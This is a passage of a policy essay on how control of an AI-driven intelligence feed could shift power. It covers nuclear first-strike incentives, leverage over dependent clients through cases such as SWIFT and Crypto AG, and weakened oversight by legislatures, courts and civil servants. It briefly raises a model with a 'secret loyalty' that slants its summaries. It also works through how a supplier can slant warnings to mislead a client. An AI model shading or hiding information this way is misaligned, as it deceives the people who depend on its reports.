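Most of these defences depend on having time to respond, which very fast technical progress could take away. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it normally would in a century, while navies would still be using submarines they had designed expecting slower progress. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, and says that AI's effect on science is still largely unmeasured.

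The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. This matters because defenders rely on decoys being cheaper than the weapons or sensors needed to deal with them. But defenders can also use AI to make decoys more cheaply, so an attacker benefits most if its rival's AI is far behind. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* adds that better missile defence would let an attacker tolerate a less perfect strike.

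*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, another forum essay, goes further and predicts that nuclear weapons will only buy time for states without comparable AI. This is speculation about systems that nobody has built, though it may be right if AI research speeds up dramatically. Nuclear states are also unlikely to wait passively. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course to have about 1,500 by 2035. If a strike destroyed 96% of China's warheads, 24 would survive from an arsenal of 600, and 60 from an arsenal of 1,500.

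An intelligence feed could help its holder mainly by finding a rival's nuclear weapons. It could combine satellite images with a driver's phone records, fuel deliveries or a technician's messages to his wife. It couldn't make missiles fly faster or stop a retaliatory strike, so even with an excellent feed, the holder would need a very powerful military to disarm a nuclear rival.

### Striking before the opponent does

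Knowing an opponent's plans can let the weaker side win a battle. In 1942 American codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack the Pacific island of Midway. The US Navy had fewer ships, but it placed its aircraft carriers where the Japanese didn't expect them. Japan lost four carriers and the United States lost one. Japan had already decided to attack, so the codebreakers' work didn't cause the battle.

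Before a war starts, however, an advantage in striking first can make peace harder to keep. In Fearon's model, let p_f be the probability that A wins if it attacks first, and p_s the probability that A wins if B does. A then needs at least p_f − c_A to stay peaceful, and B will concede at most p_s + c_B. No split can satisfy both if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

With the earlier costs of 0.1 each, suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.55 if it struck second. The range of peaceful splits shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.45, A would need at least 0.65 but B would concede no more than 0.55, so under any split at least one of them would do better by attacking. Fearon doubts that this extreme case has been common. Even the European leaders of 1914, who thought striking first was a great advantage, did not reason this way. He thinks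 a smaller advantage is more likely to make other causes of war worse.

A worldwide intelligence feed could give both sides more reason to strike first. The holder would know where its rival's forces were, and this would be most useful in the first hour of a war, before they moved. The rival might want to use its weapons before it lost them. Defense Priorities, a US foreign policy think tank, describes the worry that smaller nuclear states have reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. These states could also disperse their weapons or let more officers launch them, which would make the weapons harder to destroy but easier to use by mistake.

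A rival might attack to stop the holder from completing its feed. Suppose state A is building the feed and state B is its rival. The prize they dispute is worth 1 a year to each side, and each year counts for 90% as much as the one before, so holding it permanently is worth 10. If B goes to war now, it has a 40% chance of winning and would lose 1 from the fighting either way, so it expects 3. By next year, A's feed will have cut B's chance of winning to 20%, and A will be able to demand 90% of the prize from then on. Even if A let B have the whole prize this year, B would get only 1.9 in total by waiting. B would therefore rather fight now, although both could do better if A could commit to more generous terms in later years.

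State A can't make a credible promise to state B, because B can't enforce it once the feed is working. Fearon points out that a rising state may therefore want to give up some of its new strength. The danger also depends on how quickly the advantage arrives. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state falling behind has little reason to attack if its rival's AI brings gradual gains, but much more reason if a sudden jump would be decisive. They add that an advance inside a small data centre might be almost impossible to see from outside. A frightened government could therefore attack a rival to stop a feed that doesn't exist.

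### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In November 2021 President Biden sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to warn that the United States knew Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In December, US officials told reporters that the plan could involve as many as 175,000 troops. In early February 2022 they described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack and use it as an excuse for war. On 18 February Biden said publicly that he was convinced President Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded six days later.

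The Americans correctly predicted that Putin would invade Ukraine, but knowing this didn't give them enough leverage to change his mind. They threatened severe sanctions, but Biden ruled out sending US troops to fight in Ukraine. Putin apparently thought he could withstand the consequences and win quickly. Better intelligence might have helped if the United States could have used it to convince him that Ukraine would resist for years, but many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. They knew much more about Russia's plans than about how the war would go, because intercepted orders can reveal where an army will attack but not how well either side will fight.

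Some allies also doubted the warnings. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the enormous cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic. American intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003, which may have made their warnings harder to believe.

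The disclosures may still have made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine and easier for Western governments to agree on sanctions. No one can know how much they helped, because those governments might have reacted in much the same way to the invasion itself. Washington later had far more leverage over Kyiv, which relied on US intelligence during the war, than it had over Moscow before the invasion.

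### Bringing the advantage home

An advantage over foreign states could also make the people who hold it harder to control at home, though this is untested because no democracy has yet had a feed like this. Legislators deciding whether to refuse a general or president a war, a budget or a new power have to judge how dangerous the outside world is. If the only good evidence comes from that general or president, legislators cannot check it, just as a client cannot check the holder's feed.

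In August 1964, the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress authorised military action with only two votes against. An NSA historian later concluded that the second attack never happened and that the agency had mostly passed on the intercepts that seemed to confirm it. But legislators don't always defer to the government's intelligence. In 2013, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, even though the government had published an intelligence assessment to support its case.

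A military's dependence on the feed could give whoever controls it more leverage than persuasion would. In Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, Ajeya Cotra argues that if one company's AI pulled far ahead of every other, the police and the military might have to rely on that company for protection against its own technology. Cotra says this depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. The same reasoning could apply to a military command or a president with personal control of the feed. Legislators might have the legal right to cut off the feed's funding but be afraid to do so, because the country would lose its warning of an attack.

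Democracies have controlled better-informed militaries before. In 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander of the forces in Korea, for publicly opposing his policy. Truman could do this partly because another general was ready to take over the same army. It would be much harder to dismiss a commander if only that commander's staff could run the feed.

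## Leverage over the clients who depend on the feed

Legislators who fear losing their military's warnings already depend on a feed that someone else controls. The holder of a feed could put foreign governments, companies and armies in the same position by selling or lending them access. Sharing the feed makes it less exclusive, but the holder can then see what its clients ask, choose what to tell them, and stop answering when they displease it.

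### Watching and excluding through SWIFT

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a state can turn a shared network against the people who use it. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to connect where everyone else already is. A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the result as a bargaining advantage that an actor gets from its position in a network.

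Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send one another payment instructions. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. An international body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the records by subpoena. This demand was especially hard to refuse because SWIFT kept a copy of the records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly searched them for terrorists' money until the *New York Times* revealed the programme in 2006. European governments protested but eventually accepted the searches, as long as the United States shared what it found.

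In 2012, a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. The European Union then banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank. Regaining access became one of Iran's priorities in the talks over its nuclear programme, and the eventual deal restored it. After the United States left the deal in 2018, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks again, although this time the EU objected.

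A state needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use it. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States could read much of the world's internet traffic but had few legal ways to make American technology companies cut a country off. It also didn't want to, because it was urging other governments to keep the internet open. The holder of an intelligence feed would face fewer obstacles, since it would run the hub itself and wouldn't have to force a company to cooperate.

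The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye were less worried about such networks, arguing that they usually have several hubs, that dependence runs in both directions, and that lopsided networks tend to even out over time. History partly supports them. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by developing wireless. In 2018, when the United States threatened to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT again, German politicians began to discuss a European alternative. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* argues that the United States is now subject to this kind of pressure itself, and dates the change to its trade deal with China in June 2025. But an alternative that may exist in ten years does little for a client that needs a warning this week.

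### Crypto AG

SWIFT's members built it to save money, and governments took advantage of it later. By contrast, two intelligence agencies secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF obtained the CIA's internal history of the operation, and the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries* reprints the *Post*'s account.

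In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company in equal shares for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the agencies' names, and most of the staff never knew who they worked for.

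The rigged machines' output looked like an endless random stream of characters, but it repeated often enough for the NSA to work out the pattern. This sometimes cut the time needed to break a code from months to seconds. Crypto sold secure versions to friendly governments and rigged ones to the rest of the world. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American dictatorships and the Vatican, and the two agencies split the profits.

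At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto's machines. That isn't 40% of the world's diplomatic messages, because the NSA couldn't decode everything. The Soviet Union and China never bought from the company, though American analysts learned a good deal about both from the messages of countries that dealt with them.

During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States gave Britain information about Argentina's forces that it had obtained this way. The machines also let the United States follow Iran's private discussions while Iran held 52 Americans hostage from the Tehran embassy. Negotiations still dragged on for more than a year. Greg Miller, who investigated the story for the *Post*, described this as a limit of espionage in an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *More on Crypto AG* (2020). The Americans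 knew how Iran was reacting to each offer but had none that it would accept quickly.

An agency that acts on a client's secrets also risks losing the client. Miller and Mueller (2020), in *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage*, report that Argentina, Chile and other dictatorships used Crypto's machines to coordinate Operation Condor, their joint campaign against opponents in the 1970s. The CIA's history largely leaves out how much the United States knew about its clients' killings and whether it could have intervened. If the United States kept quiet to protect its source, it put its exclusive access to the feed ahead of the lives of the people those governments killed.

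Some clients had suspicions but couldn't confirm them. Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of Crypto's salesmen, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he had no idea that the machines he sold were rigged. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), describes Swiss investigations that were also inconclusive. Army specialists examined a machine from a neighbouring country in the early 1980s and could neither prove nor rule out tampering. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company but couldn't establish who owned it.

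Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993. It did not tell the police or the ministers in charge of it, and it learned to use the weakness to read other countries' messages. According to Swissinfo, the current ministers learned of the affair only in autumn 2019.

The Germans left because they thought the risk of exposure had become too great, and Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018. By then anyone could get strong encryption online, so the company mattered much less. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase. The operation had survived a salesman's arrest, incriminating documents that came out in the 1970s and careless remarks by President Reagan.

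The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation believes that Crypto never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, partly because Swiss officials could inspect the machines or even influence their design. They could do so only because the company developed and built the devices in Switzerland. An AI supplier's client would find inspection much harder. An engineer can compare a circuit with its manual, but nobody can yet read a large language model's internal numbers well enough to be sure what it will do in every situation.

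### What a supplier learns from a question

The CIA and the NSA still had to intercept the messages that Crypto's clients sent to one another, but the holder of an AI feed would receive its clients' questions directly. If a finance ministry asks how long a neighbour's banks could survive a run, and then how other countries have introduced capital controls, the holder can guess what the ministry is worried about. Even without reading the questions, the holder can learn something from a sudden rise in the number that a defence ministry sends at three in the morning.

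How much a supplier of AI models sees depends on where the model runs and who stores the records. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes the problem for US agencies. If an analyst uploads a document to an ordinary commercial service, the company may use it to train later models or keep it temporarily in storage that its staff can see. Agencies therefore keep secret documents in a separate library on secure servers. When an analyst asks a question, software finds the relevant passages and sends them to a commercial model that also runs on secure servers. Many of these systems delete the question and answer when the session ends, so the model never learns from them.

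Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and servers. Agencies also have to protect secrets from their own staff. An analyst who works on Iraq can use the model to search only the documents she has permission to see, so she can't use it to get the names of agents in China. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, calls the underlying problem a "Catch-22" because a model with enough information to do its job holds too many secrets. The Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, attracted more than a million users in its first months, but it still handled only unclassified work in April 2026.

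These arrangements work because the client already has the documents and needs only the model. A feed is harder to use privately because the documents belong to the holder. The client could copy the whole feed and search it on its own machines, but few holders would agree to hand over everything they sell, and the copy would soon be out of date.

Cryptographers have a cleverer method called private information retrieval. In its simplest version, two organisations hold identical copies of a database in which every record is a number. The client asks one of them for the total of a random selection of records. It asks the other for the total of the same selection, with the record it wants added, or removed if it was already there. The difference between the two totals is the record, and each organisation has seen only a random list, so neither can tell which record the client wanted. The method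 fails if the two compare lists, and each has to process about half the database for every request. The client must also know the record's position in the database, and retrieving a record this way is much simpler than answering a question such as "who is likely to replace the finance minister?"

A client that hides its questions from the supplier can still get a misleading answer. The supplier may have chosen which facts to include, or the model may have a secret loyalty and slant its summaries without the supplier's staff knowing.

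### Shading the answers

A supplier can mislead a client even when the client knows exactly how the supplier slants its reports. *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, proves this using the example of a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers apply to a feed.

Suppose 30% of the ships that enter a country's ports carry illegal weapons. The interior ministry considers seizing a harmless ship as bad as missing a dangerous one, so it seizes a ship only if it believes the chance of weapons on board is at least 50%. With no other information, it would never seize any. The supplier of the ministry's intelligence feed knows which ships carry weapons but wants the ministry to seize every ship, perhaps because the cargoes belong to the supplier's competitors.

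An honest supplier would flag 30 ships in every 100, and the ministry would seize those. The supplier can do better for itself by flagging all 30 dangerous ships and 30 of the 70 harmless ones. Half of the flagged ships then carry weapons, which is just enough for the ministry to seize them. The ministry seizes 60 ships in every 100, even though it knows the supplier's rule and reasons correctly.

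In general, let p be the share of real threats and t the belief at which the client acts, with p below t. The supplier flags every real threat and a share f of the harmless cases, where

f = p(1 − t)/((1 − p)t)

The client then acts with probability

p/t

No rule can do better. The client knows the rule and the true rate, so its beliefs must average out to p across all cases. It acts only when its belief is at least t, so it can't act in more than p/t of cases. If the ministry insisted on being 75% sure, the supplier could get it to seize at most 40 ships.

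The ministry gains nothing from this feed, because in every 100 ships it seizes 30 harmless ones instead of missing 30 dangerous ones, and it considers the two errors equally bad. A real supplier would probably have to leave the client some benefit to retain it, but could still keep most of the value of its information.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The ministry has no other information and agrees with the supplier that 30% of ships carry weapons, and the supplier chooses its rule in advance and keeps to it. If the supplier could change its mind after looking at each ship, it would flag them all, and a ministry that expected this would ignore the flags. Software makes it easier to keep to a rule, because an alarm with a fixed threshold treats every ship the same way and the client can test it. But if the ministry wrongly believed its supplier was honest, the supplier could flag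 all 100 ships, at least until the ministry noticed how many were harmless.

Clients may take a while to notice the deception. Half of the alarms in this example are false, but honest warning systems can have a far higher share of false alarms when threats are rare. If a ministry complained, the provider would reply that a false alarm is better than a missed threat, which is often true.

An independent second source of information weakens the supplier's influence. Suppose the ministry hires an inspector who correctly identifies 80% of dangerous ships and 80% of harmless ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the supplier's. If the feed flags a ship but the inspector thinks it is harmless, the chance that it carries weapons falls from 50% to 20%, and the ministry lets it go. The table shows what happens to 100 ships.

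| What the ministry relies on | Ships seized | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 |
| An honest feed | 30 | 0 |
| The slanted feed | 60 | 30 |
| The inspector alone | 38 | 20 |
| The slanted feed and the inspector | 30 | 12 |
| A feed with a new slant that allows for the inspector, and the inspector | 43 | 20 |

The supplier's best response is to change its rule so that it gives a strong warning about 17 ships, most of which carry weapons, and leaves the ministry unsure about the rest. This raises the number of seizures to 43, only five more than the inspector alone would have caused. If the inspector were always right, the supplier would have no influence. But an inspector who secretly relied on the same feed would repeat its false alarms, and the ministry would again make 60 seizures, with much more confidence in them.

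There is no public case of an AI supplier slanting a government's warnings this way. The example proves only that doing so could be profitable, and that knowing about the slant isn't enough to protect a client.

### Cutting a client off

Withholding intelligence is easier to observe than slanting it, because the client notices immediately. In early March 2025, days after President Trump and President Zelensky argued on camera at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed the pause on 5 March. The US government also suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplies commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. On 11 March, about a week after the pause began, Ukraine agreed to a proposed 30-day ceasefire, and the United States said it would resume intelligence sharing immediately.

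Trump's envoy for Ukraine, Keith Kellogg, compared the suspension of intelligence sharing to hitting a mule on the nose with a piece of wood to get its attention. This was an unusually frank description of leverage over a client. But the United States had also paused weapons deliveries at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the loss of intelligence contributed to Ukraine's agreement to the ceasefire proposal.

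People also dispute the military effects. One Ukrainian officer told Time magazine that the pause had cost hundreds of lives. In the same week, Russian troops broke through in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024, and soon retook the main town Ukraine held there. But Russia had been attacking the Ukrainians' supply roads for weeks, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found no clear link between the pause and the Ukrainian collapse. Accounts also differed on what the United States had withheld. Some said it withheld everything, while others said warnings about incoming attacks continued.

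Ukraine's army has also depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern and eastern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022, and that the outage disrupted an attempt to surround Russian troops. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters was right, Musk affected the outcome of a battle without consulting the army fighting it.

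Starlink has also favoured Ukraine. For years, Russian units depended on smuggled terminals, with no contract and no one to complain to if they lost service. In February 2026, SpaceX agreed to serve only terminals on an approved list, and Ukrainian officials said that many Russian units lost their connections.

Restrictions can also affect clients who have nothing to do with the dispute. In April 2026, during the American war with Iran, Planet Labs told customers that it would indefinitely withhold its images of Iran and the surrounding region at the US government's request. Journalists and researchers who had used the images to check both sides' claims lost a source of evidence. European and Chinese satellites still passed over the region, so the restriction didn't cut everyone off from images of it.

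How much a holder can demand depends on how quickly the client can replace it. If losing the feed costs a client c a week and a substitute takes n weeks to arrange, the client should refuse any demand that would cost it more than

nc

Suppose a country suffers 10 units of harm for each week it goes without warnings. If it can switch to an ally's feed in two weeks, cutting it off does at most 20 units of harm. If it has to build and launch its own satellites, which takes four years, the harm is about 2,000 units. Each cut-off also gives every client a reason to shorten the time it would need to replace the feed, so a holder that cuts clients off often will eventually have fewer clients to threaten. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, whereas a year earlier the United States had provided nearly all of it. Outsiders can't check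 that figure, and a large share of the reports isn't necessarily a large share of their value.

Instead of openly cutting clients off, a holder can give them an inferior version from the start. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect AI companies to keep more of their best systems for their own use, because those systems can speed up their own research and sharing them would help competitors. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that outsiders know very little about what companies use internally. If the holder of a feed did the same, its clients would fall behind it without ever losing service, much like the governments that bought Crypto's weaker machines and thought they had the best.

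### Contractors that are hard to leave

A client that owns all the data can still become dependent on a supplier. The Pentagon, for example, uses Palantir's data-fusion software in Maven. In 2025 the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Faceless War* (2026). The essay warns that when armies and government agencies share a few suppliers, one breach or outage can disable several of their systems at once. It also argues that these companies' commercial interests won't always match those of the armed forces.

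Palantir usually replies that it sells software and isn't a data company. It says clients own and control their records, and that it doesn't sell or pool them and processes them only as clients instruct. This addresses concerns about surveillance better than concerns about how hard it is for clients to leave. A police force may own every record in the system and still depend on Palantir for the thousands of connections its detectives have made between them.

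The New York Police Department ran into this problem in 2017, when it decided to replace Palantir's software with its own system. According to BuzzFeed News, the department still had its original data, but the two sides disagreed about whether Palantir had provided the analysis in a form the new system could use. The department did leave, so its dependence wasn't absolute.

Switzerland avoided this problem by turning Palantir down. The Swiss magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025 that federal authorities had done so at least nine times. An internal army report had concluded that US authorities might gain access to Swiss data, and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists in a crisis. Palantir disputed the magazine's account and went to court in Zurich to make it publish a reply. A supplier's promises can't remove the risk of US access, because American law might one day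 require the company to provide it.

Suppliers can also withdraw. Google let its Pentagon contract for Project Maven lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the Pentagon continued with other companies. The Pentagon was also able to bar Anthropic during their dispute in 2026. Few other clients are so large that suppliers compete to replace one another.

France's domestic intelligence service is in a more typical position. It first bought Palantir's software in 2016, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, when no French company could offer anything comparable. French officials have talked about a domestic replacement for years, and the government has paid for work on one. The service still renewed its Palantir contract in December 2025 for another three years.

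## How legislatures, courts, civil servants and voters lose the ability to check power

Almost everything a parliamentary committee can learn about the intelligence agency it oversees comes from the agency's own records. France's intelligence service could look for another software company, but the committee has no other source to turn to. Courts, reporters and voters have milder versions of the same problem. The holder of an intelligence feed could interfere with two abilities people need to restrain a government. They have to be able to find out what it is doing, and to talk, plan and change their minds before it finds out what they are doing.

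| Check | What people need to find out | What they need to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | What agencies have done, and on whose orders | Draft findings, witnesses and voting intentions |
| Courts | Where evidence came from, and whom the state has watched | Deliberations before a ruling |
| The press | What officials would rather hide | The identity of sources |
| Civil servants | What an order is for, and whether it is lawful | Doubts and complaints they haven't yet raised |
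| Opposition parties | What the government has done, and what voters want | Campaign plans and internal disputes |
| Protest movements | How many other people would join | Organisers' names, and plans until the day |

Much of this privacy is temporary. Courts publish most of their rulings, and a protest has to be public to work. But a government that learns of a protest three days early can arrest the organisers.

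### The CIA's search of Senate investigators' files

In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its interrogations of terrorism suspects. The Senate committee that oversees the agency began to examine the written records instead, and in March 2009 it voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, said in a Senate speech, *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014), that the committee had wanted the documents in its own offices, as in earlier investigations.

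The CIA made the documents available only in a building it leased in Virginia, on a computer network it had built and ran. It supplied 6.2 million pages with a search tool but no index. The committee's staff had their own drive on the network. Feinstein understood from an exchange of letters with the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, that the only people at the agency with access to the drive would be technicians.

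In 2010 the CIA removed more than 900 documents that it had already given the committee. Feinstein said CIA staff first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, then blamed the White House, which denied giving any such order. The agency apologised. That year, committee staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review of the documents. Feinstein said the drafts acknowledged serious wrongdoing, some of which the CIA disputed in its official 2013 response to the committee's 6,300-page study. Staff took a printed portion of the review to their Senate office, and Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete version.

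The CIA's lawyers suspected that the committee already had copies and had obtained them improperly. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how technicians searched the committee's drive three times between 9 and 12 January 2014 on the lawyers' instructions. John Brennan, then the CIA's director, ordered a halt on 14 January and told Feinstein about the search the next day. But the agency's security office carried on. It ran a keyword search on all the emails that the committee's majority staff had sent on the network, and read some of them.

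On 7 February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible hacking. He had been chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and Feinstein said the committee's study mentioned him more than 1,600 times. She called the referral a potential attempt to intimidate her staff.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) found no factual basis for the hacking allegation, which relied on inaccurate information from the CIA's lawyers. It also concluded that two lawyers and three technicians improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so, and that the technicians were not candid about it. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation. Brennan had publicly denied in March that the CIA had hacked Senate computers. PBS reported that in July he apologised and set up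 a board to consider discipline.

A former senator, Evan Bayh, chaired the board, but three of its five members were senior CIA officers, and it recommended no punishment. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) argues that no signed agreement covered how to handle a suspected security breach, and that users saw a warning at every login to expect no privacy. By the board's count, CIA staff had opened five of the committee's emails, none of them about anything substantial. In a statement published by the CIA (2015), Bayh called this a mistake made without bad faith. The board also rejected the finding about the technicians' candour and recommended written agreements for any future shared network.

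Even on the board's account, the Senate's investigators had worked for years on a network where the agency they were investigating recorded everything they did. The committee still published a long summary of its study in December 2014, but the work had taken more than five years, and staff had finished it under threat of prosecution. An agency with today's AI might not need to open any emails, because it could infer much of what investigators were going to conclude from a log of which documents they searched for, reopened and printed.

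### Courts and the press

Judges who approve secret surveillance usually hear only from the government. In 2011 John Bates, a judge on the US surveillance court, wrote that for the third time in less than three years the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. The court learned of these errors because the government eventually reported them. Outsiders can't check the court's reasoning when its decisions stay secret, as with its March 2026 ruling on Section 702.

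An ordinary court can act only when somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations couldn't challenge Section 702, because they couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to do so. The government kept that information secret.

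Judges also need to know how an investigation began. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intercepts and informants, and told agents to leave the unit out of their reports and testimony. The agents could then present the case as the result of a routine traffic stop. A defendant who doesn't know about an intercept can't challenge its legality in court. The holder of a feed could use the same method to hide selective prosecution.

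Reporters depend on sources who believe nobody will identify them. In 2013 the US Justice Department admitted it had secretly obtained about two months of records for more than 20 Associated Press phone lines while looking for the source of a story about a bomb plot in Yemen. The records contained no conversations, but they helped investigators identify a former FBI agent, who went to prison. Prosecutors had to demand the records from phone companies and eventually tell the AP, but the holder of an intelligence feed might already have such records and never have to tell anyone.

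### Civil servants

An abusive order usually needs officials to carry it out, and they can delay it, refuse it or tell a journalist. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, calls civil servants a neglected source of democratic resilience. They can resist because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. Nagawa uses cases from democracies and autocracies to argue that AI is making officials easier to observe. Governments collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader could then find and punish apparently disloyal officials across an entire civil service.

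The blackmailed judge's calculation also applies to civil servants. Suppose an official rates the harm of carrying out an order at 20 and the harm of losing her job at 100. She has reason to stall as long as the chance of being caught and fired is below 20%. If her manager sees only finished work, that chance might be 5%. Software that compares how long each official spends on each kind of file might raise it to 60%.

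The software doesn't have to be very accurate to deter resistance. Suppose that ten officials in a department of 1,000 are quietly resisting, and the software flags nine of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 59 people, 50 of them wrongly. A leader who dismissed them all would lose 50 loyal officials, but the other 941 would learn to avoid anything that might look like delay.

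Some American evidence supports both parts of Nagawa's argument. According to Lawfare, a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to Trump's impeachment. The administration released the aid after the disclosure, and the Senate acquitted Trump. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump appointees had told Environmental Protection Agency managers that Elon Musk's government efficiency team was using AI to look for staff messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it wasn't using AI to make personnel decisions.

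A government could also replace officials with software. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) argues that Musk's plans for AI had more to do with consolidating power than with helping the public, although another administration could use the same technology well. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI as capable as people could push a free society towards despotism, partly by automating officials' discretionary decisions. They also worry about the opposite outcome, in which the state loses its legitimacy because private groups with powerful AI outperform it.

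But elected governments are entitled to have officials carry out their policies. An official who secretly obstructs a tax that people voted for is overruling the voters, who can't vote her out. J. Edgar Hoover was also unelected, and the presidents he served had too little control over him. Investigators also need good records of what officials do. CIA technicians, for example, didn't mention their searches of the Senate's files when the inspector general first interviewed them.

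Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' autonomy to cover this kind of data. One possible rule would let an independent inspector search staff records for evidence of crimes but forbid ministers to use those records to rank officials by loyalty. The law could also protect officials who openly refuse or report an unlawful order, without protecting those who secretly obstruct a lawful one. Some cases would still be hard, because officials often have to act before a court has decided whether an order is lawful.

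### Opposition parties

Hoover's reports from the 1964 Democratic convention and the attack on Androulakis's phone both involved rivals for power, as did a phone hacking during a national election campaign in Poland. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used Pegasus, spyware that its maker says it sells only to governments, to break into Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019. Brejza was running the main opposition party's campaign for much of that time. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages from his phone.

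The governing party, Law and Justice, won about 16 percentage points more of the vote than Brejza's alliance, but only four more seats than it needed for a majority. Nobody can tell whether the hacking affected the result. The party admitted that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied using it against political opponents. It lost power in 2023, and the next government's justice minister reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against nearly 600 people between 2017 and 2022.

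### Protest movements

The best measurements of how AI affects protest come from China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, draws on news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and on 28,023 contracts that police and other security bodies awarded to facial-recognition companies, found among about three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centred on a city, rose by roughly 18 incidents (one standard deviation), its security agencies awarded about 0.7 more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter.

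Places with more unrest may differ in other ways, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only unrest predicted by the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather but is unlikely to directly affect what the police buy. The estimated effect was larger with this method, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

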